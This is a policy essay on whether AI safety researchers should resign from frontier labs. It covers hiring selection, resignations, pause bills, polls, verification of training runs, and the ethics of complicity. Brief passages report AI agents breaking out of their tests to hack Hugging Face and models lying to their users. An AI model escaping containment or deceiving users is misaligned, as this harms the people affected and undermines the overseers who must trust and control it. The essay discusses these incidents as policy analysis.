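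No lab has published data like this. The large surveys of AI researchers sample people who publish at academic conferences and aren't designed to compare frontier labs. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including OpenAI and MIRI. The 44 who replied gave a median estimate of about 30% for the chance that the future would go drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their makers intended. There were too few replies from too many organisations to show much about how views differ by employer, and the survey was run only once, on people who had already chosen where to work.

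Public statements are a poor guide to what researchers believe, because people may stay silent without changing their minds. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. An outsider who read only the published papers might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's researchers had stopped worrying.

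The reverse can happen too. Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported on a letter from current and former staff of the two companies. Thirteen people signed it, and all the current OpenAI employees did so anonymously. By July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed the petition on pacing AI development, a huge increase even for a fast-growing industry. Some signatories must have become more worried, but others may have held the same views in 2024 and found it safer to express them once their bosses agreed. Signing the petition also did not require a high P(doom).

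For individuals, the best available evidence is what they have written. Carlsmith set out his views on the danger of AI and on restraining its development before he joined Anthropic, and in 2026 he was still arguing that the world needs to be able to halt that development. So far he looks like a counterexample to Elmore's claim. But he had been there for only about a year by then, and a philosopher who has published his opinions for a decade has more to lose by abandoning them than most engineers do.

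### What campaigning does to recruitment

Campaigners for a pause affect who joins the labs as well as who leaves. Alexander discussed this in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (August 2022; also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), where he imagined a world in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He said AI safety already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams belonged to DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing most to make AI more capable.

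Alexander set out the case that, if delay is the best hope, people in AI safety might at least "glare a little" at a friend who takes a capabilities job, or campaign for regulation. The common counterargument was that the leading labs were unusually willing to listen to safety researchers, and that hostility might end this and let less careful companies take the lead. AI Impacts observed at the end of that year that people who feared extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down.

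The mood has changed a great deal since. Alexander now thinks there is a consensus among his fellow rationalists and effective altruists, two communities that worried about AI early, that companies should stop development unilaterally and staff should quit. Mowshowitz denies that there is a consensus even for working only towards a global pause. But some campaigners now condemn people who join the labs. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, Elmore called him a "sellout". Shapira interviews her in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* about whether to shame such people publicly.

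Shame works mainly on people who care what the safety community thinks of them. An engineer who has never worried about extinction won't turn down a job because Elmore disapproves, but a worried one might. Unless the campaign also alarms people outside the community, it removes the most worried applicants from the pool. In the invented lab, this cut the share of worried applicants from 10% to 5%.

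There is little sign that public alarm has put people off the field as a whole. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to do alignment research, grew about twentyfold over three years that included the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Getting in had become nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Nobody can say how much of the growth came from campaigners, the technology itself, or salaries at the labs, where many trainees hope to work. But if talk of a moratorium frightened researchers away, it attracted many more. Tsimerman's move from mathematics in 2026 suggests that alarm can attract very senior people too.

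So labs should have little trouble finding junior staff who are worried, if they want them, but more trouble finding experienced people. A commenter on Halberstadt's post disputed his claim that labs can always find an equally good replacement. The commenter had the impression, based partly on the flaws of people they knew in these jobs, that top companies sometimes leave alignment posts empty or fill them with noticeably weaker candidates. The commenter also thought that METR and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws, probably reduce the risk more per person than most labs' alignment teams. Both groups are also short of talent, and they can hire only people who care about the danger, whereas a lab can hire anyone able to do the work.

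This is a good objection to counting only who remains in the labs. If Benton's old job at Anthropic went to someone less worried, Anthropic became slightly less cautious, but METR gained a person it could have found almost nowhere else. Halberstadt partly accepts the objection. He says anyone with a more useful safety job elsewhere should keep it, and that he was writing for people whose alternative, like his own, is ordinary software work. The selection argument is much stronger for them, because no safety organisation gains a worried colleague when they stay out of the labs.

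Campaigners could avoid some of the harm by discouraging people from pretraining and other capabilities work but not from testing or alignment. Worried staff would then stay where their worry is most likely to affect a decision. But the teams that build the models, such as the one Coxon came from, would become less worried, and they are often the first to see what a new model can do.

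## Whether quitting and campaigning can bring about a pause

Campaigners who discourage worried people from joining the labs may leave the labs less cautious. That could still be worthwhile if public pressure brings about a pause. By December 2026, after nearly four years of campaigning, no government had imposed one, though far more politicians took the idea seriously than in 2023.

### Two open letters

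More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no lab agreed to one, so the campaign failed on its own terms. OpenAI did part of what the signatories wanted anyway. That April, Altman told an audience at MIT that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Google, meanwhile, was training Gemini, which it announced in May.

The campaign did better at getting attention. Within days of the letter, YouGov was asking Americans about a six-month pause. In May the heads of three leading labs signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where the United States and China signed a joint declaration on the risks. The letter probably helped, but it came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which politicians would have noticed anyway.

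In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, made a different demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This range of supporters made it hard for either American party to dismiss the ban as the other side's cause.

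But the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence includes no test for it, so there is no clear point at which a lab would have to stop. The 2023 signatories had named a model, GPT-4, that anyone could compare with the next one. Under the 2025 statement, labs could keep training larger models without openly defying it, and they did. No government adopted the ban in the following year.

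### What followed Coxon's resignation

Jan Leike, who was far more senior than Coxon, gave a very similar warning when he left OpenAI in May 2024. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post drew about 1 million in two days when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's had more than 115 million by the day after he posted it, according to Mills. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times Leike's total. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people than that saw it.

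Several colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Besides Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down.

Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he too agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon had written that solving the problem might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but Amodei's essay of 12 September ruled out a halt. According to paddo, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a fair judgement in September, but two months later Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei hasn't credited Coxon with that decision.

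Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*). Both men wanted international safeguards. Amodei suggested an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing them. Bengio went further and called on governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

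The American government refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global bodies. China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China risked nothing by offering this while the United States was refusing, so the offer did not show whether China was sincere.

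Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the US Treasury secretary said the United States and China had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security. By 29 September, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was reporting that a dialogue on AI had begun. These talks resemble the small first steps that MIRI suggests, but they don't limit what either country can build.

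Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's posts. Most were Democrats, and the laws they wanted ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a full pause. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found no sign of urgency among the Republican leaders who controlled both houses. The House had four working days left before the election, and its Speaker planned to spend part of them on a bill about data centres. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

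### How much the resignation caused

Some effects of Coxon's resignation were indirect effects of an accident that summer. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and hacked Hugging Face, and in late August two investigations revealed how serious the attack had been. Ten days before Coxon resigned, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) ranked the attack among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like this one had helped spur him to speak out, according to *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026).

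Much of what happened afterwards was also under way before he left:

| After the resignation | Before it |
|---|---|
| Amodei published his plan for pacing AI on 12 September | Anthropic had called in June for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development |
| Lab chiefs addressed the Security Council on 23 September | The Council had debated AI in 2023 and 2025 |
| Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to pause advanced AI on 23 September | Sanders was already drafting it |
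| OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution" | He had signed the July petition on pacing AI |

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes Anthropic's request in June. The UN session is the clearest case of something that would have happened anyway. Britain first took AI to the Security Council two years before the Council's 2025 debate, as Lammy reminded members in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at that first meeting, so a lab leader's presence wasn't new either. South Korea convened the 2025 debate during the General Assembly's high-level week, according to UN News (2025), and France convened one during the same week a year later. Coxon may have changed how seriously delegates listened.

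His effect on Congress looks more real. Lichtenberg finds no earlier warning that politicians of both parties answered so quickly, even though some signers of the July petition were much more senior than he was. Within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation brought three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate together behind one bill. The accident alone had not done this in July, though its worst details weren't public until late August.

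People disagree about why this warning spread when earlier ones hadn't. paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that events in 2026 had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. Lichtenberg points to opposition to data centres. Public opinion had turned against them in February and March, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". A little organisation also helped. The *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story ready 18 minutes before the posts, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day.

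These explanations are compatible, and most of them make Coxon less important. Replaceability applies to resignations as well as jobs. If the public was ready to listen, someone else might soon have set off a similar reaction. David Robinson quit OpenAI within about a month. Coxon may have brought the reaction forward by only a few weeks, but those weeks came before an election, when candidates were deciding what to say about AI.

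### Do public resignations work?

Zvi Mowshowitz headed one section of his reply to Alexander "People Quitting Major Labs While Raising Alarms Obviously Works". He described the reaction to Coxon as a preference cascade, which can occur when many people privately hold a belief that they think is risky to express. When one person says it openly and suffers no great harm, others feel safer agreeing, which encourages still more people to speak. This fits what happened at Anthropic, where Hubinger, Marks and finally the chief executive endorsed at least part of what Coxon had said.

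Alexander doubts that quitting helps to win a pause, and treats the idea that it does as one of the assumptions behind SURA. Others doubt that the attention Coxon received meant much, and paddo writes that a view count does not amount to a policy. Lichtenberg raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. The audience may also lose interest as quickly as it became interested.

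Some experts who take AI's dangers seriously drew a different lesson from the summer's accidents. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the accidents had generally been security incidents, and that better security might be a more achievable first step. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks people should debate attacks on infrastructure and biological risks. Someone persuaded by either of them might support stricter testing but oppose a pause, so campaigners can't assume that everyone Coxon frightened now supports one.

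Mowshowitz is right that a resignation can work in the sense of starting a public argument. It is harder to say whether resigning is a good use of one person's career, because most resignations don't start one. Lichtenberg lists five well-known departures since 2023, by Hinton, Sutskever, Leike, Sharma and Coxon, and only Coxon's set off a reaction on this scale in Congress.

Suppose one public resignation in five has an effect like his, and that such an effect raises the chance of a worldwide pause from 5% to 6%. On average a resignation then adds 0.2 percentage points. For the pessimist in the earlier calculations, who put the risk of catastrophe at 90% in a race and 20% under a pause, this lowers the total risk by 0.14 points:

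0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14

A safety researcher would have to make the race about 0.15 points less dangerous to do as much good by staying as by resigning, and very few individuals could. But one in five is much too high, since the list leaves out everyone who resigned with a warning and got little attention. If the rate is one in a hundred, each resignation lowers the risk by only 0.007 points, and a good alignment researcher might well do more good by staying. Later resignations may also have less effect than Coxon's, because the public has already heard the message.

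### A pause bill, an election and the polls

Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar unveiled a bill that included a pause, the first result campaigners could point to. Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but this one went much further than most. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

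The department would also have to work with the State Department towards international bans on superintelligence. Once the pause ended, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, this could cover models already in use, since current models sometimes lie to their users. The sponsors would need to specify how much deception would trigger the ban.

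Some lab staff endorsed the bill without resigning. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

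The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. The November midterms improved the prospects for a successor. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and groups campaigning for AI safety did well while those funded by the industry did poorly, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). But Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Most bills also need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and Trump could veto a pause, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

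For years Americans have told pollsters that they want AI development to slow down. YouGov asked about the six-month pause in April 2023, and Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a similar question soon afterwards. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned a poll that July. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute published polls in the autumn of 2025.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
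|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, in several wordings | 58–61% in favour, 19–23% against |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A pause on AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
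| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never |

Public support depends on how the question is worded. People favour slower development more than a pause, and Gallup's 80% were choosing to keep safety rules, which hardly anyone opposes. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once somebody proved it safe. In October 2026, a month after Coxon's posts, an AP-NORC poll still found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. The polls' questions differ too much to show whether he changed anyone's mind.

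Gallup also found that 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician could promise either to slow AI development or to stay ahead of China, and most voters would approve. Campaigners already have public agreement in the abstract, but they need voters to care enough about a pause to base their vote on it, and to keep supporting it when opponents say that China will win.

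### The protest outside Anthropic

On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, demonstrators gathered outside its San Francisco offices to demand that the government ban recursive self-improvement (RSI) or that the labs stop it voluntarily. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) accepts that Anthropic's leaders have real convictions but thinks they greatly overestimate their ability to race to the limit of what is safe and stop there. Raemon also suspects that OpenAI would be less keen on self-improving AI if Anthropic were less keen on it. In Raemon's view, Anthropic's employees now need a very strong reason to do their ordinary jobs instead of spending all their time arguing with their leaders or lobbying politicians.

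The protest was energetic and well attended, and reporters covered it, although the organisers had planned it only a couple of days ahead. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, was encouraged but thought it "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some placards carried inside jokes, and one read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker who had just shouted "shut it down!" took the microphone back to explain that this meant recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli thinks a passing reporter would have seen a family squabble and missed the urgency.

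The protesters were friendly because many of them know and like people who work there. Friendliness might also serve a purpose, because worried staff could be valuable allies and might resent a hostile crowd. Tadepalli replies that such people will understand. Tadepalli helped organise the University of California graduate students' strike in 2022 and met many students who liked their supervisors and feared spoiling the relationship. The organisers explained that the dispute wasn't personal but kept their message as harsh as before, and the professors accepted this.

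The comparison only partly works. The striking students could put pressure on the university by withholding their labour, whether or not their professors agreed. The protesters outside Anthropic don't work there, so if they want the labs to stop voluntarily, they need employees to apply that pressure. If they mainly want a law, Tadepalli is probably right, because voters and politicians won't understand a joke about METR. Employees may also be hard to reach. Tadepalli quotes Jasmine Sun's report in *The New York Times* that when employees asked about stopping alone, Amodei told them to stop listening to outside activists.

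In a comment on Raemon's post, StanislavKrym asked how campaigners could convince politicians or Chinese researchers without evidence that Anthropic's own models are misaligned. To an outsider, most of the alarming behaviour of 2026 came from OpenAI's models. That is a problem for a protest aimed at one company, but also a reason to demand rules for all of them. Investors didn't seem worried about a ban, since Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price that day.

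### Rivals and the size of the lead

If one lab stops, others can carry on. An American law would bind every lab in the United States but leave developers abroad free to continue. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Trump said the same week that America was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He meant this as a reason to keep going, but a longer lead also makes it less risky for a country to pause.

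Estimates of the lead vary because they compare different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of ability into a single index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it when Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026, five points above the best OpenAI model. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress. But eight days after that release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude's score.

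Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares the best closed models with the best model anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch made a similar comparison of hacking ability in October.

| Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI's best public models, November 2026 | About a week between equal scores (Epoch) |
| Leading American companies | A few months at most (Amodei) |
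| Best closed models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months (Raschka) |
| Closed and open-weight models at hacking | 6 to 7 months (Epoch) |
| American and Chinese models | At most 6 to 12 months (Amodei) |

None of these figures covers the models that labs keep to themselves, which may be further apart or closer together. Followers can also look closer to the leaders than they are if they train their models for the tests.

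A single leading company that paused in November 2026 would therefore have fallen behind within days or months. If every American lab paused, Chinese companies might draw level in three months to a year. They might take longer to pull ahead, because they learn partly from the answers of American models and would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. They also rely on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, to which a new American rule restricted their access in November. *The Business Times* reported that month that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely. An American pause combined with strict chip controls could last longer than the estimates suggest, but without an agreement it would still end with China level or ahead.

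Short leads are just as much of a problem for Plan C. In the earlier example, Alder had six months to spend on alignment research, but a real lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI might have only a few weeks before the other overtook it. To get three months or more, the main American labs would have to halt together, which requires much of the coordination Plan C is meant to avoid. An agreement between a few American companies is still far easier to imagine than a worldwide treaty.

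Alexander's main complaint about stopping alone is that it throws away the lead, and a company with a small lead has less to throw away. In the earlier numbers, each month of lead added five percentage points to the 10% chance of survival if careless companies led. With a one-month lead, Plan C would therefore offer 15%, and the overall chance of survival would be 30%:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3

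A company that stopped would then only need to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to 25%. That is still a lot for one company to achieve, but far less than the 50% needed with a six-month lead.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

Even governments that wanted to pause would need to know that others weren't cheating. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally store a copy of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the stored copies matched a run the developer had declared.

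Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1% of a country's chips were working on a secret run, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This works only for chips the inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all Nvidia H100s running at half speed in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁵ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4, in about 40 hours. But they would need around 200 megawatts of power, which would probably show up in satellite images and electricity records. Spreading the chips across many small sites would make them easier to hide but harder to use for a single large training run.

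A ban on recursive self-improvement is harder to check than a limit on training. AI agents doing AI research use the same chips as agents serving customers and look much like them from outside a data centre. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a government would also have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement. Inspectors would need access to a company's records and staff, as METR had at Anthropic, and China would have to allow the same. For the near future, a pause on large training runs seems much more enforceable than the ban the protesters wanted, though it would not cover some of the research they fear most.

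### What happens when a pause ends

Critics also worry that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. During the pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Labs could then train a model far more capable than the last one, without first building the intermediate models that might have revealed its faults. People in the field call this a compute overhang.

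Labs could have much more computing power after a pause than before it. Suppose that during a two-year pause the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, which is the estimate MIRI uses for algorithms. Labs would then have four times as many chips, each doing nine times as much useful work, so their next models could use the equivalent of 36 times as much computation. In the worst case, AI would soon be as capable as if nobody had paused, and safety researchers would have spent two years studying weaker models.

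That case assumes that chips and technical improvements would accumulate just as fast during a pause. Companies buy chips largely because they expect to train and sell better models, so a long halt would probably cut orders. Researchers also discover many improvements by running large experiments, which a strict pause would prevent. In a 2023 article, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for past technologies that had leapt ahead after an interruption and concluded that there were no good examples. AI could still be the first, since software can spread to millions of existing chips almost immediately.

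Governments could also lift the limit in steps. If they let training runs grow only sixfold a year after the pause, labs would return to their old pace without catching up on the two lost years, and evaluators could study each new generation before the next arrived. Enforcement would have to continue after the pause, when companies would gain most from breaking the limit. A brief pause by one company would create little overhang, since at the same rates effective computation would build up by only about a third in two months. The overhang is therefore a poor reason to reject a short pause, though the end of a long moratorium would need careful planning.

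## Whether taking part is wrong even if it lowers the risk

Someone could accept that working at a frontier lab would make a catastrophe slightly less likely and still refuse the job, because they think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone. They object to complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong by helping others commit it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but a colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. If only the effects matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning neglected the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, beyond their responsibility for what they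 could have prevented others from doing.

Halberstadt's argument for taking alignment jobs closely resembles the colleague's advice to George, except that an alignment researcher's own work is meant to prevent the harm.

### Mowshowitz's rule

Mowshowitz opens his November reply to Alexander by suggesting that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that", and ideally tell others to stop too. He says he is "not a deontologist" (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong however much good they do), but building such a thing strikes him as the sort of act a deontologist would call evil.

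He argues that the labs' work might kill everyone, and that helping with such work is wrong without an extremely good reason. To conclude that staff should quit, he also needs to assume that expecting a rival to build the same technology anyway isn't a good enough reason.

Mowshowitz's rule allows exceptions, so it puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue. Alexander says supporters of SURA hold a stricter rule, that stopping is the only ethical course whatever rivals do. Even a strict rule needs a threshold, because much ordinary research has a tiny chance of ending in disaster. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would be far above any sensible threshold.

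The people at risk also haven't agreed to take that risk. A surgeon may perform an operation with a one-in-ten chance of death if the patient consents. Alexander could reply that surgeons also operate without consent on unconscious patients when waiting would be more dangerous, and that Plan C is for an emergency of that kind. But the labs helped create this emergency, so it excuses them less than it would excuse the surgeon.

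### If every lab thinks it is the most responsible

Vitalik, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, bases his objection on the golden rule and on Kant's principle that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act. He learned much of this from Alexander. In an old essay, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, unlike violence, which is symmetric because it works equally well for people who are wrong.

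Vitalik calls Plan C "the exact opposite" of these ideals. A lead over rivals is a symmetric weapon, because it would help a careless company as much as a careful one. He also suggests that in a typical conflict both sides may have equally good grounds for thinking they are right. If so, a side that tramples on the other for the sake of justice looks much like one that is selfish.

Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff keep working because they expect every rival to behave worse, and the staff of any other lab could reason the same way.

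Suppose two labs, Maple and Oak, each believe that their own superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and the other's a 40% chance. If both race, each lab has an even chance of finishing first, and hurrying adds five percentage points to the risk from either system. If both stop, the risk is 5%.

| What the labs do | Risk as each lab sees it | Risk if both are equally careful |
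|---|---|---|
| Both race | 35% | 35% |
| One stops and its rival carries on | 40%, in the view of the lab that stops | 30% |
| Both stop | 5% | 5% |

Each lab races because it thinks stopping alone would raise the risk from 35% to 40%. But they can't both be the safer lab. If each system really carries a 30% risk, either lab could lower the danger by stopping alone, since its rival would no longer need to hurry. Although both labs are sincerely trying to protect humanity, together they produce a 35% risk when they could have had 5%.

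More generally, let s be the risk a lab sees in its own system, t the risk it sees in its rival's, and h the risk that hurrying adds. Racing looks better than stopping alone when:

(s + t)/2 + h < t, or t − s > 2h

In the example, each lab estimates a gap of 20 points between the two systems, and hurrying adds five, so racing looks better than stopping. If Maple considered that Oak is just as confident and halved its estimate of the gap, racing would look no better than stopping.

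One lab in the example may in fact be more careful than the other. But a lab's belief that it is more careful is poor evidence that it is, because its rivals would probably believe the same about themselves whether or not it was true.

In the reply to Vitalik that Pace quotes, Alexander defends staying in the race only as a fallback if bargaining for a mutual pause fails. This answers part of Vitalik's criticism well. If every lab were willing to accept a halt that inspectors could check, and raced only when others refused one, no lab would race.

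By that standard, though, it was too early in December 2026 to say that bargaining had failed. Altman and Brockman had proposed shared limits on 30 November, and Kaplan had replied for Anthropic only on 4 December. Under Plan C, the careful companies would widen their lead during these talks, which might give rivals reason to doubt that they meant to stop.

### Lesser evils and doomsday devices

Alexander also offers four analogies for supporting the better side in a bad contest, including the two about Ukraine and nuclear disarmament. In another, he says that both major American parties lie constantly, but that he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He compares SURA to asking good citizens to stop voting for Democrats, or asking Democratic candidates to drop out mid-race and let the Republicans win. In the remaining one, he says he hates Twitter and wishes nobody used it, but doesn't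 ask honest people to leave it to the dishonest ones.

Pace replied on 3 December with four analogies of his own. In one, Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are preparing to overthrow it. A second group plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, Pace asks, should it reward the second group or arrest its members too? Another has the same structure, but the plotters are two countries collecting enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction.

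Pace then imagines TwitBook, a social network so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly rival, FaceSpace, and promise to make it safe once everyone has joined. Finally, he imagines working for an AI safety company that decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's and "slightly smarter about safety". He asks whether he should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

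Pace doesn't explain why his comparisons are better, leaving readers to judge for themselves. The main difference is that in all of Pace's cases, a win for the better side creates the danger that side says it wants to prevent, while a Democratic victory doesn't carry the particular dangers Alexander sees in a Republican one. Alexander accepts that even a careful company could kill everyone, so Pace's analogies are closer to AI in this respect.

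In Pace's Mexican and nuclear examples, however, the government has already stopped the first group, so the second has lost its excuse. Alexander is asking about the hardest part of the problem, which is what to do when nobody has stopped the careless companies. Pace's examples support a law that binds every lab, which Alexander would welcome, but they give little guidance to an employee in a country without such a law.

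FaceSpace is a fairer test because TwitBook is still spreading. Joining FaceSpace would make sense only if it was likely to win and its owners would fix it afterwards. Most people would doubt that the owners would fix it, and anyone who doubts that a leading lab would halt at its most profitable moment has the same reason to reject Plan C. Their objection is then partly a prediction about how the lab will behave.

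### Three jobs

Whether a person can avoid complicity depends on how broad the rule against it is. Three versions of the rule differ in whether they cover someone who trains more capable models, someone who does alignment research at the same company, and someone who audits the company from outside.

| Rule | Training models | Alignment research | Outside auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't make a potentially deadly system more capable | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the research has that effect | Allowed |
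| Don't work for a company that is building one | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Don't give such a company anything it needs to continue | Forbidden | Often forbidden | Forbidden if the company needs the audit |

Training more capable models breaks all three rules. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin judge complicity partly by how much a person contributes to the wrong and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. A pretraining researcher contributes directly and wants the model to become more powerful, even if they hope someone will use that power well.

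Alignment researchers are harder to judge. They may hate the race and try to make its products less dangerous, but their work can also help the race continue. Brakes make a dangerous car safer, but they also let the manufacturer sell it. Alexander describes SURA as telling alignment staff to quit along with capabilities staff. Mowshowitz's wording, about helping to build the system, leaves more room for someone whose research could show that the company should stop.

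Some researchers believe that merely working for an AI company makes them complicit in what it does. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance by AI. Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner had spent months urging the company to adopt stronger restrictions, and that about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement. Turner objected to particular uses of AI, which a better contract could have ruled out, but no contract would satisfy someone who thinks the next model itself might kill everyone.

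Outside auditors have the best case for taking part. They don't make the model more capable, and an honest audit is what Alexander calls an asymmetric weapon, because only a company that has earned a favourable report can get one. Auditors could still become complicit by approving a system they believed might kill everyone, or by letting a company advertise their involvement while it hid important evidence. If the law required companies to pass an audit before releasing a model, auditors would be necessary to every release, but they could also block a release.

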